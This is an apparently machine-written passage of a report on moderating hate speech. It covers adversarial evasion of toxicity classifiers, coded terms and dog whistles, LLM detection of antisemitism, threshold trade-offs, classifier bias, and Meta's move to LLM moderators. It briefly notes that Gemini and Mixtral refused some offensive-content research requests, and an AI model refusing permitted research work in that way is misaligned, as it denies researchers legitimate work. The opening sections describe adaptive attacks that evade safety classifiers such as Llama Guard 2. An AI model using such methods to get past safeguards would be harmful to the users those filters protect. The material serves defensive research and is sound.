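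Switching off heads also improved accuracy more for texts about some targeted groups than others. For BERT on Jigsaw's comments, accuracy on altered texts rose by 49.7 points for texts about Black people and by 90 points for texts about Hindus. On ToxiGen, the smallest gain was 9.8 points, for texts about Chinese people, while the gain for texts about Native Americans was more than 40 points with either model. Several groups in the Jigsaw data, including Hindus, had fewer than 30 altered texts, so the most extreme figures are unreliable. Part of the difference may also come from the share of each group's texts that were toxic. If switching off heads mainly corrects errors on harmless texts, a group with a larger share of toxic texts will seem to benefit less.

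### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Furniturewala and Zubiaga created the altered texts by attacking the original classifiers, then tested the repaired classifiers on the same texts. They also checked that the chosen heads worked on texts they hadn't used to find them, and the results differed by less than one point. But those texts came from the same attack on the same unrepaired classifiers. Someone with full access to a repaired classifier could run the attack again to search for weaknesses in the remaining heads.

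Their results for Llama Guard 2 suggest that such an attack would often work. ToxiGen texts that had evaded BERT or RoBERTa evaded Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, but when the researchers attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, they succeeded on 80.5% of texts. A classifier can thus resist texts designed for a different model and still be easy to attack. A repaired classifier is also a slightly different model, so it may resist the old texts only because they weren't designed for it. The researchers also didn't measure how switching off a head in Llama Guard 2 affected its accuracy on unaltered texts.

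Other repairs face the same problem to different degrees. Cleaning fails if a character is missing from the site's tables, and each new version of Unicode adds characters. But look-alikes work only if readers mistake them for ordinary letters, and an operator can keep adding such characters to the tables. Retrained classifiers are harder to assess because nobody can list everything they have failed to learn.

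An operator can measure some of this before relying on a repair. They can leave an entire type of change out of the training data and then test the classifier on that type, instead of on new examples of familiar types. They can also run an adaptive test on the complete repaired system, including the cleaning steps, and compare its evasion rate with the old system's under the same number of attempts.

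## Finding coded terms and reading them in context

Cleaning and retraining don't help with a code that no moderator has noticed. Before software can do anything about "You are a lighthouse", someone has to discover that members of the forum use "lighthouse" to mean "idiot". Then a person or a model has to work out which posts use the word as an insult and which are about lighthouses. These two tasks need different methods, and a system can do well at one and badly at the other.

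A word list contains only codes that someone has already found, and it treats every use of them alike. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles 19 English words, such as "snowflake", that have gained derogatory meanings while keeping their ordinary ones. Together they have 44 derogatory senses and 73 neutral ones. The paper also cites a 2017 test by Davidson and colleagues in which keyword matching had a false positive rate of up to 76% when separating hate speech from merely offensive language.

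### Ways of discovering a code

Traditionally, experts compile a glossary of coded terms, either from published sources, as Mendelsohn and colleagues did for dog whistles, or from a group's own posts. This is laborious, and the glossary will lack a new code until an expert notices it.

Software can speed up the search by looking for words that appear in the same contexts as known codes. A program such as Word2Vec gives each word a vector based on the words that usually surround it. The similarity of two words with vectors a and b is

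similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the words have nothing in common. If forum members write "you absolute lighthouse" as often as "you absolute idiot", the two words will have similar vectors, and a search for the nearest neighbours of "idiot" may find "lighthouse".

This works poorly when a word's harmless meaning is much more common than its coded one, because Word2Vec gives each word only one vector. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ice", which can mean methamphetamine. Sentences about frozen water far outnumber those about the drug, so the vector for "ice" stays close to other words for cold things.

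Comparing two periods or two communities can make a rare meaning easier to see. Software can calculate one set of word vectors from last year's posts and another from this year's, then list the words whose neighbours have changed most. A changed meaning is only a reason to look more closely, since most new slang isn't hateful.

Franzese and colleagues used a longer time span to build their lexicon. They started with 21,263 entries from nine collections of abusive language and kept only the words that appeared at least four times both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then gave a language model each word's dictionary definitions but withheld the word itself, because such models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. This method can document how a word changed, but it can't find a coded term that is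 missing from all nine collections.

Masked-word prediction starts from plain words for a forbidden topic, such as the names of drugs. Zhu and colleagues' software collects sentences that contain one of these words, hides the word, and has BERT predict what could fill the gap. The software filters out sentences that reveal little about the hidden word, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which almost anything could complete. It keeps more informative ones, such as a sentence about six overdoses in one town, where the missing word is almost certainly a drug. It ranks the words that best fit these sentences as possible euphemisms. A second program then tries to match each euphemism to a particular plain word, for example "pot" to marijuana.

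On the best datasets, 40–45% of the top 20 candidates were correct, which gives moderators a useful list to check. But the euphemisms were for drugs, weapons and sex, and people who sell drugs use the code word in much the same sentences as the plain name. Hate codes are more varied, and many don't name a group at all.

### The FETCH test

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested how well such methods find dog whistles. They gave each system a collection of posts and 20% of the known dog whistles in it, and the system had to find the other 80%. Most of the known dog whistles came from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary.

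The easiest of the three collections had about 16,000 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 had identified a dog whistle in each. The second had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The hardest had 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a listed term.

Besides word vectors and masked-word prediction, Sasse and colleagues tested their own system, EarShot. It turns every post into a vector and finds the posts closest in meaning to those with known dog whistles. One version then has a language model list the dog whistles in these posts. The other keeps only the posts that a classifier or language model flags, and extracts their most important words.

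The measure was F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight because a person has to check every candidate:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table gives the best result for each method, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Masked-word prediction | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EarShot, extracting words from flagged posts | 14.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
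| EarShot, with a language model listing the terms | 23.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

All these scores are low. On Twitter, the version of EarShot that had Llama 3.1 8B list the terms found 60% of the hidden ones, but only about one candidate in 106 was correct, so a moderator would have to sort through thousands of wrong suggestions. The version that extracted words produced a very short list. About 10% of its suggestions were correct, but it found only 1.5% of the hidden terms, or about two of roughly 140.

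Masked-word prediction did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Sasse and colleagues say this is because the model can fill a gap only with a single token, while many dog whistles are phrases. A version that predicts phrases did little better, probably because an earlier filtering step discarded the more complex ones.

No system found the emoji codes, which the models' tokenisers handle badly. The systems also missed everyday phrases such as "Federal Reserve", which appear in too many innocent contexts, and they favoured old terms over recent ones. When EarShot uses a hate speech classifier as its filter, it can discard coded posts that moderators need to see, because such classifiers often give them low scores. On Gab, this version of EarShot mostly found open slurs, while word vectors found some subtler terms.

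The scores may be too low because a system lost points for finding a real code that was missing from the glossary. They may also be too high, because the language models may have seen the glossary during training, and a real platform would have a far smaller share of posts with listed terms than the one in seven in the Twitter collection. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better.

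Another option is to give a model access to search. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) applies this to newly coined Chinese terms, since platforms can't practically retrain their systems every time the vocabulary changes. Searching won't help with a code that only insiders discuss, so a moderator still has to start with the posts.

### One phrase with two readings

Once a code is known, the remaining task is word-sense disambiguation, or deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. In "Dual citizens need two passports," the term refers to nationality. Sasse and colleagues quote an anonymous Gab post that calls for a petition to keep "dual citizens" out of American government. To many readers, this repeats an old accusation that Jews are loyal to Israel instead of their own country. But someone could oppose dual citizens holding public office without thinking of Jews, so a moderator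 might need to see the writer's other posts.

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models could recognise dog whistles without being told which term to look for. They used 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. For comparison, 62 crowd workers did the same tasks, choosing terms and definitions from a list. The table gives accuracy.

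| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Pick out the term | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| Give its coded meaning | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

GPT-4 often detected a problem in a sentence but identified the wrong words as the cause. The crowd workers' results also suggest that moderators without special knowledge of these codes would miss many of them.

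Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by telling the model the term and its coded meaning. They gave it about ten sentences containing the term and asked which ones used the coded meaning. They repeated the request and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On 124 hand-labelled sentences, three rounds with GPT-4 had 95.7% precision for coded uses. However, discarding inconsistent answers lowered recall, and Gemini performed much worse with more rounds. Gemini and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, also refused some requests because the content was offensive.

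They used this method to build Silent Signals, a collection of 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles. A keyword search of Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress produced about 7.1 million possible examples. GPT-4 classified a random sample of 100,000 three times, and the collection contains those it consistently labelled as coded. About 80% of them come from Reddit.

The researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand and found that 85.3% used the term with the meaning in the glossary. If that rate holds throughout, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples don't. The earlier test covered only 13 terms, so the drop from 95.7% isn't surprising. Some of the apparent errors were coded uses with a different meaning, and counting these as correct raises the rate from 85.3% to 89.4%.

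Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned that Muslims feared the American campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. A moderation system that made the same mistake would penalise people for objecting to prejudice. The check covered only examples that GPT-4 had accepted, so it doesn't measure how many coded uses GPT-4 rejected.

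### The vocabulary of two extremist forums

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied language that extremist groups use among themselves. They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. Software picked 3,050 candidate words from each. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then decided whether seeing each word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 399 words from Stormfront and 1,401 from Incels.

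Of seven open models from 2023 and 2024 given the same task, Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 of 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. Much of the difference comes from Incels users reusing a few word parts, such as "maxx", which make new words easy to spot. Without the 570 accepted words that contain one of seven such parts, the best F1 for Incels was 71.0%.

Better prompts helped, though the most useful addition depended on the task. A short prompt gave only the word and a definition of in-group language. Using the experts' full instructions instead, which included the forum's name and ideology, raised the best model's F1 by about ten points for both forums. Adding posts that contained the word made most models accept more words as in-group language, both correctly and incorrectly, so F1 didn't consistently improve.

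Example posts were much more useful for explaining what a word meant. Experts judged 44.7% of Llama 3.3's definitions of Incels words correct when the model was given the short prompt, and 90.3% when it was given the full instructions and ten posts. For Stormfront words, 73.5% were correct with ten posts, perhaps because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meanings are hard to guess from context. Examples can also mislead. One transphobic meme shares its name with a helicopter, and all ten sample posts for it were about real helicopters.

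These results concern group membership, not hatefulness. Incels users also use their vocabulary to discuss exercise and health, so its presence is a reason to read a post carefully but doesn't show that the post is hateful. Further training on the forums' posts did help a smaller model detect some kinds of hate speech. Posts from Incels helped with misogyny, and posts from Stormfront helped with hostility to immigrants.

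### How well LLM moderators recognise antisemitism

Antisemitism is hard for LLM moderators to detect because it relies heavily on old stereotypes and hints. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism from 2019 to 2023 in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. People had labelled 17% of the tweets as antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of 0.66, even after the researchers ran it 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer.

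Putting the full policy in the prompt, including the Alliance's examples of antisemitism, didn't always help. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B, had a lower F1 than with the short definition alone. Giving the models specific steps raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with a general instruction to think step by step. The steps were to look for sarcasm and coded language, decide whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it, and consider the writer's overall attitude to Jews.

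Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of these errors, mostly harmless tweets that the models flagged. Another 25% involved quotations or news reports, where the models more often missed antisemitism. The models also flagged a baseball player's nickname because it resembled a slur. Some errors arose because the people who labelled the tweets could look at images, links and replies that the models never received.

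In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) tested newer models on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. Gemma 4 31B, an open model Google released in 2026, did best, with an F1 of 0.83. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.66 for English tweets. The published accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the German posts were antisemitic, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

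They also tested whether including the account's name helped. A Jewish newspaper that describes an antisemitic incident, for example, probably isn't endorsing it. Adding the name raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B. The newest models gained little or nothing, apparently because they could already recognise reporting and criticism from the text alone.

Overall scores don't show the large differences between kinds of antisemitism. Wiedemann and Wehrend divided antisemitism into 26 categories and measured how well gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, recognised them. The table shows eight of these and the agreement between an expert and a second human coder.

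| Category | Posts | Model's F1 | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to boycott Israel | 17 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Jewish power and conspiracies | 121 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons with Nazis | 21 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Holocaust denial | 13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Distortion of the Holocaust | 19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Jews as liars | 14 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Jews as inherently evil | 31 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
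| Insults | 13 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

A low F1 may partly reflect an unclear category when the human coders disagreed, as they did about posts that portray Jews as liars. The coders agreed fairly well about distortion of the Holocaust, so an unclear category can't explain the result there. Most categories have too few posts for precise figures. People also dispute whether some categories, including boycott calls, are antisemitic, so the scores measure agreement with one codebook.

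Neither study is a good test of private codes. Wiedemann and Wehrend collected only posts with words such as "Jew", "Israel" or "Zionist", and the English tweets also came from conversations about Jews and Israel. A post that refers to Jews only with a juice box emoji would probably not be in either collection. The studies also didn't let writers adapt to the model. In EvoHarmBench, such adaptation roughly doubled the share of harmful posts that LLM moderators missed.

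*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on definitions from a related task, in which GPT-4o sorted reports of antisemitic incidents on American campuses by type. Defining the types raised its F1 for historical antisemitic symbols and stereotypes from 61.8% to 74.7%, but hardly changed its result for physical assault, which was already about 87%. Examples were more helpful for actions such as destroying property. With Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, definitions increased the share of harmless reports about Jewish events that it labelled antisemitic from 1.6% to 13.4%.

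Explaining how codes work can also help language models find them. Firoozfar and colleagues added their classification of coding mechanisms to the prompts of three models. On their dataset of TikTok and Bluesky posts, all three models were better at both recognising coded posts and finding the coded words with this classification than with any of four older ones or none.

### Different models, different verdicts

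An operator who switches models may get a different result for the same post. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. On the 958,500 hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. GPT-4o averaged 0.569.

Part of this difference may be only a matter of scale. If one system scores every sentence higher than another, an operator can set a higher threshold for it. But the systems also differed in how they scored one group relative to another. Mistral's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.970 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.943, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.814 and 0.417. No single change of threshold would make the two systems agree. OpenAI's larger gap may be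 reasonable under a policy that protects religion but not political opinion, so an operator has to know which policy the model is applying.

The systems also disagreed about offensive words in friendly sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Coded terms raise the same problem when someone quotes or jokes about them. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date. An operator should retest known codes whenever the model changes.

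### A working routine for moderators

Software suggests too many wrong terms and models often misread real ones, so an expert needs to decide whether a candidate term is really coded. Candidates can come from user reports, moderators, other organisations' glossaries or discovery programs. The next step is to collect posts that contain the term, from different writers and dates, with the surrounding conversation.

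Ten posts may not be enough. If a share p of all posts with the term use the code, the chance that n randomly chosen posts include no coded use is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 20% of the posts containing a term use it as code, a random sample of ten will include no coded uses about 11% of the time. If only 5% do, a sample of ten will include none 60% of the time, and a sample of 60 will include none about 5% of the time. Searching where the suspected group is active makes a rare code easier to find, but only a random sample from the whole site shows how common the harmless uses are.

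Someone who knows the group should then read the posts and decide what the term means. In doubtful cases, a second reader is useful, preferably someone from the community the code targets. If they accept the term, they can record it in an entry like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term and variants | "lighthouse", "lighthousery" |
| Coded meaning | "idiot", "stupidity" |
| Who uses it | Regular members of one forum, mostly in replies |
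| Signs of coded use | Aimed at a person; follows "you absolute" |
| Harmless uses | Buildings, travel, company names, posts that explain or criticise the code |
| Evidence | 21 of 60 randomly chosen posts used the code |
| Date of decision | 1 December 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 |

The entry can also guide an LLM moderator. When a post contains "lighthouse", software can add the coded meaning and the harmless uses to the prompt and ask which meaning fits. This resembles the easier task in Kruk and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 did well. The prompt should allow "can't tell" as an answer, and the operator should count refusals separately from posts judged harmless. The 60 posts the experts have already read can serve as a first test of the model.

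At the review date, a reviewer repeats the random sample. If only 3 of 60 posts now use the word as code, it may have spread to people who mean nothing hateful by it, or the forum may have moved on to another term. The reviewer should update the list of harmless uses and look for new variants. Marking an old entry as inactive is better than deleting it, because a group can return to a code it dropped.

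Publishing the entries would let outsiders check them, but it would also show members which codes moderators know. Zhu and colleagues argue that people notice when a term goes on a ban list and invent another. It is unclear how quickly this happens, but publishing an entry's variants and signs of coded use would make it easier for a determined group to learn what the site can detect.

A site can publish its rules and general examples while keeping its working entries on coded terms private. It can share those entries with researchers and other moderators under an agreement. De Kock and colleagues share their data this way, though their stated reason is to prevent misuse such as unjust profiling. Outsiders are less likely to notice mistakes in private entries. Sasse and colleagues warn that systems for finding coded terms may misread the language of minority communities as hateful, or expose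 coded language that protects activists and marginalised people. Independent reviewers should therefore see the private entries, and a user who appeals should learn which expression led to the decision.

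## Setting thresholds and dividing decisions between scores and people

Some hateful posts will score below the threshold even after an operator has cleaned the text, retrained the classifier and recorded the known codes. Lowering the threshold catches more of them, but it also flags more acceptable posts, and some groups of users get far more of these wrongful flags than others.

### The cost of a lower threshold

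Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 posts a month, of which 10,000 are hateful: 8,000 in plain words and 2,000 disguised. The table compares two thresholds, using invented detection rates.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hateful posts flagged | 80% of 8,000 = 6,400 | 90% of 8,000 = 7,200 |
| Disguised hateful posts flagged | 20% of 2,000 = 400 | 50% of 2,000 = 1,000 |
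| All hateful posts flagged | 6,800 | 8,200 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 1% of 990,000 = 9,900 | 3% of 990,000 = 29,700 |
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 41% | 22% |

Lowering the threshold catches 1,400 more hateful posts but wrongly flags 19,800 more acceptable ones, about 14 for every extra catch. The higher threshold produces about 1.5 wrong flags per catch, and the lower one produces 3.6 overall. An operator who looked only at that overall average would think each extra catch added about a quarter as many wrong flags as it did.

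Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged post. If software removes it, the operator has to believe that leaving up one hateful post does more harm than removing 14 acceptable ones. If a moderator reads it first, the main drawback is the extra reading time. At 30 seconds a post, the monthly workload grows from about 139 hours to 316.

Lowering the threshold also targets disguised posts poorly, because 800 of the 1,400 extra catches are plainly worded. Suppose the site keeps the higher threshold and adds a cleaning step that raises detection of disguised posts from 20% to 50% but wrongly flags another 0.2% of acceptable posts. It would catch 600 more hateful posts and wrongly flag 1,980 more acceptable ones, or 3.3 for each extra catch. An operator should normally try fixes like this before adjusting the threshold.

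### Who gets flagged by mistake

A false positive rate of 1% is an average over everyone who posts. Suppose 5% of the acceptable posts are in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and it wrongly flags 5% of them. That makes 2,475 wrongful flags, a quarter of the 9,900 in the table. The rate for everyone else is about 0.8%, and the overall rate is still 1%, so the operator won't notice the problem without measuring the dialect separately.

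Researchers found this kind of bias years ago. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of "white-aligned" English. They also cite evidence that human moderators' stereotypes can pass into the labels and then into classifiers. Narrow training data adds to the problem. In one early collection, a single author had written 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author 90% of the racist ones, so a classifier could learn to treat one person's writing habits as signs of hate. Researchers have since developed ways to reduce dialect bias, so an operator can't infer from the older findings how a current model behaves, but they are a good reason to test it.

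Hartmann and colleagues ran their own tests from March to August 2024 on English texts from four research collections. The table gives the results for two of them, HateXplain and ToxiGen. HateXplain consists of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, while ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements in which it is mostly implied.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
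|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google's cloud service | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is probably a misprint. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and the paper's reported accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

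All five services flagged at least two-fifths of the harmless texts in HateXplain, and all five missed at least a third of the hateful ones in ToxiGen. Amazon's did much better on longer comments from news sites, where it flagged 7.5% of harmless texts and missed 8.1% of hateful ones. A vendor's single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how its service will perform on another site.

Some of these errors come from the threshold and some from the scores. Perspective missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts, but its AUC was 82.9%, so it usually scored a hateful text above a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's AUC was only 65.0%, so moving its threshold would help much less. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poor thresholds caused some of the errors, and they criticise most of the vendors for giving customers little guidance on choosing one.

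Group names caused many of the false positives. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, although half were harmless. When the researchers swapped the names of majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences, using "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, a rise of that size would flag a harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.6.

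To find other causes, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, descriptive statements (such as a factual sentence about discrimination) made up 9–35% of the false positives, replies that opposed hate 6–9%, reclaimed words up to 10%, and dialect 1–7%. These are shares of the false positives, not error rates. If only 1% of the texts were in dialect, for example, a 7% share would mean that the service wrongly flagged dialect far more often than other text.

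The readers disagreed with some of the collections' labels. They judged 2–13% of the supposed false positives hateful and 7–12% of the supposed misses harmless, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3% of the misses, but this is weak evidence that it is a minor problem, because none of the four collections was designed to test disguised text.

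The audit has no category for algospeak, but people who use it could be wrongly flagged. Someone asking about contraception may write "seggs" for "sex", and a classifier that links odd spelling to abuse may flag the post. Restoring the standard spelling doesn't always help, because a filter for sexual content may then flag the word. An operator can check for these errors by adding harmless posts about health and sex to the test set, in both plain and altered spelling.

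Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled people began to censor themselves or left the platform after their posts were wrongly removed. Those who stay may disguise more of their words, which would make unusual spelling an even weaker sign of hate.

Moving to another site may not help users if that site uses the same model. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, gives the example of posts about Palestine, which platforms have disproportionately classified as terrorist content. If a language model has learned this bias, the bias will affect every platform that uses the model without correcting it.

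### Two posts that software and people both missed

Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) examines two posts from May 2025 that Meta's software and its reviewers both got wrong. The Board hears appeals against moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

One post was a Facebook video from Brazil that used a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. It labelled the men "Real Madrid" and "Barcelona" and added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The other post was an Instagram comment under a video condemning a racist incident in Ireland. The commenter used monkey emojis to mean Black people and looked forward to having "glorious fun" with them on the street.

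Meta's classifier rated the Brazilian post acceptable and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta prioritized neither for human review. When some of those users appealed, human reviewers left both up. Meta removed them only in July 2025, after the Board selected the cases.

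A lower threshold would not have helped with the Irish comment, because the classifier took no action on text whose language it couldn't identify. A safer system would send such posts to a person instead of treating them as acceptable. In the Brazilian case, a routing fault assigned the post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta also blamed incomplete reviews and mistakes in applying its emoji guidance. According to the Board, that guidance already required reviewers to consider the whole post and the conversation around it, and listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison.

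Meta's policy at the time also made misses more likely. Until 7 January 2025, its systems found and removed hateful posts without needing a report. Since then, Meta has generally waited for a user or partner organisation to report a post, and it has focused its classifiers on explicit violations to reduce wrongful removals. Meta also told the Board that it was using LLMs more widely to recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. Rechecking flagged posts can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't catch hateful posts that the first classifier missed. Meta didn't use LLMs in either of the two cases.

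Blocking the monkey emoji would have been a mistake. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that drew the most engagement on each platform over a year. Most were about actual monkeys, or were memes and harmless pranks. In discussions of Black people, some posts used it as an insult, others to condemn racism, and some appeared to come from Black users joking about themselves.

The Board made three new recommendations, and Meta responded to them in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated 10 April 2026).

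| Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Audit the training data and regularly add new hateful uses of emoji in all languages | "Implementing in full" |
| Bring together its existing measures against hateful campaigns, including those that don't name their targets | "Work Meta already does" |
| Monitor hateful emoji before, during and just after major sporting events | "Implementing in full" |

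Meta commits to less in its first answer than the answer's label suggests. The Board wants to see detailed results of an audit and the improvements that follow. Meta replied that it already generally updates the data daily and would consider how to share relevant insights with the Board in confidence. Those updates rely partly on user reports, so they can include new codes, but they don't show whether the data covers every language well. Meta plans no further updates on the second recommendation. For the third, it promised to report on its work during the 2026 World Cup.

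### Meta's move to LLM moderators

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools were built on large language models. Meta said it would use them only where they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

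As part of its case for the change, Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. It also says they can adapt to changing code words, slang and emoji meanings. If so, the systems could reduce the kinds of error in the Board's two cases. But none of the early results in the announcement is about hate speech. They concern other problems, such as scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, Meta says the AI found twice as much violating content as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

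Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. The News International, citing the Financial Times in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), said AI's share would exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

By July, Meta was saying the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. It repeated both figures in November, after employees described the change to the Guardian as "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that staff said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had lost a third or half of their people, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

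Both accounts could be true, because Meta's 13% is an average. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 900 on scams and spam and 100 on hate speech. If AI reviewed the same posts and made 740 mistakes on scams and spam and 130 on hate speech, it would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 30% more on hate speech. In its statement, Meta gave no separate figures for hate speech or for individual languages, and did not say whether the 13% refers to the number of mistakes or the rate per decision. A system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total if it reviews many more posts.

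The staff accounts are also limited, because employees who handle complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong, and the published quotations are anonymous. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The number may have risen because more users knew about the group and contacted it, and the counts don't show which takedowns were wrong or whether AI was responsible.

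A faulty appeals process can leave any moderation system's mistakes uncorrected. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes an English teacher who lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later, in what the article describes as an automated decision, and told her she couldn't request another review. Over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for humans to review appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts in the New York Times report behind the article, so these cases are poor evidence about the new LLMs.

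Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The 0.1% figure is also a share of all content, so it doesn't measure how often removals are wrong, which is what a user whose post has disappeared needs to know.

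In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, say AI could reduce wrongful removals, improve explanations and make reviewers' work less distressing. But they warn that it still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they want regular audits of its performance in practice. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announces a study that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. If the study reports results by language and type of violation, it could settle much of the dispute.

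### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some transparency about automated moderation. Three sets of rules in the act matter most to someone who uses toxicity scores.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy, their possible rate of error and any safeguards. The largest platforms must also give the accuracy figures for each official EU language, which makes it easier to spot poor results in languages other than English.

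Article 17 normally requires a site that removes or restricts a post, or suspends an account, to tell the user which rule or law and which facts it based the decision on, whether automated tools played a part, and how to contest the decision. "Your post scored 0.91" would not be enough, because it doesn't name a rule. For a coded term, a useful explanation would identify the expression and the meaning the moderators gave it.

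Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the response, and the platform can't decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". This limit on automation applies only to complaints, so a platform may still let software remove a post without a person reading it first.

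Small companies are generally exempt from the reporting and complaint rules, but they must still give reasons for their decisions. Even a small forum in the EU that removes posts based on toxicity scores therefore needs a way to explain those removals.

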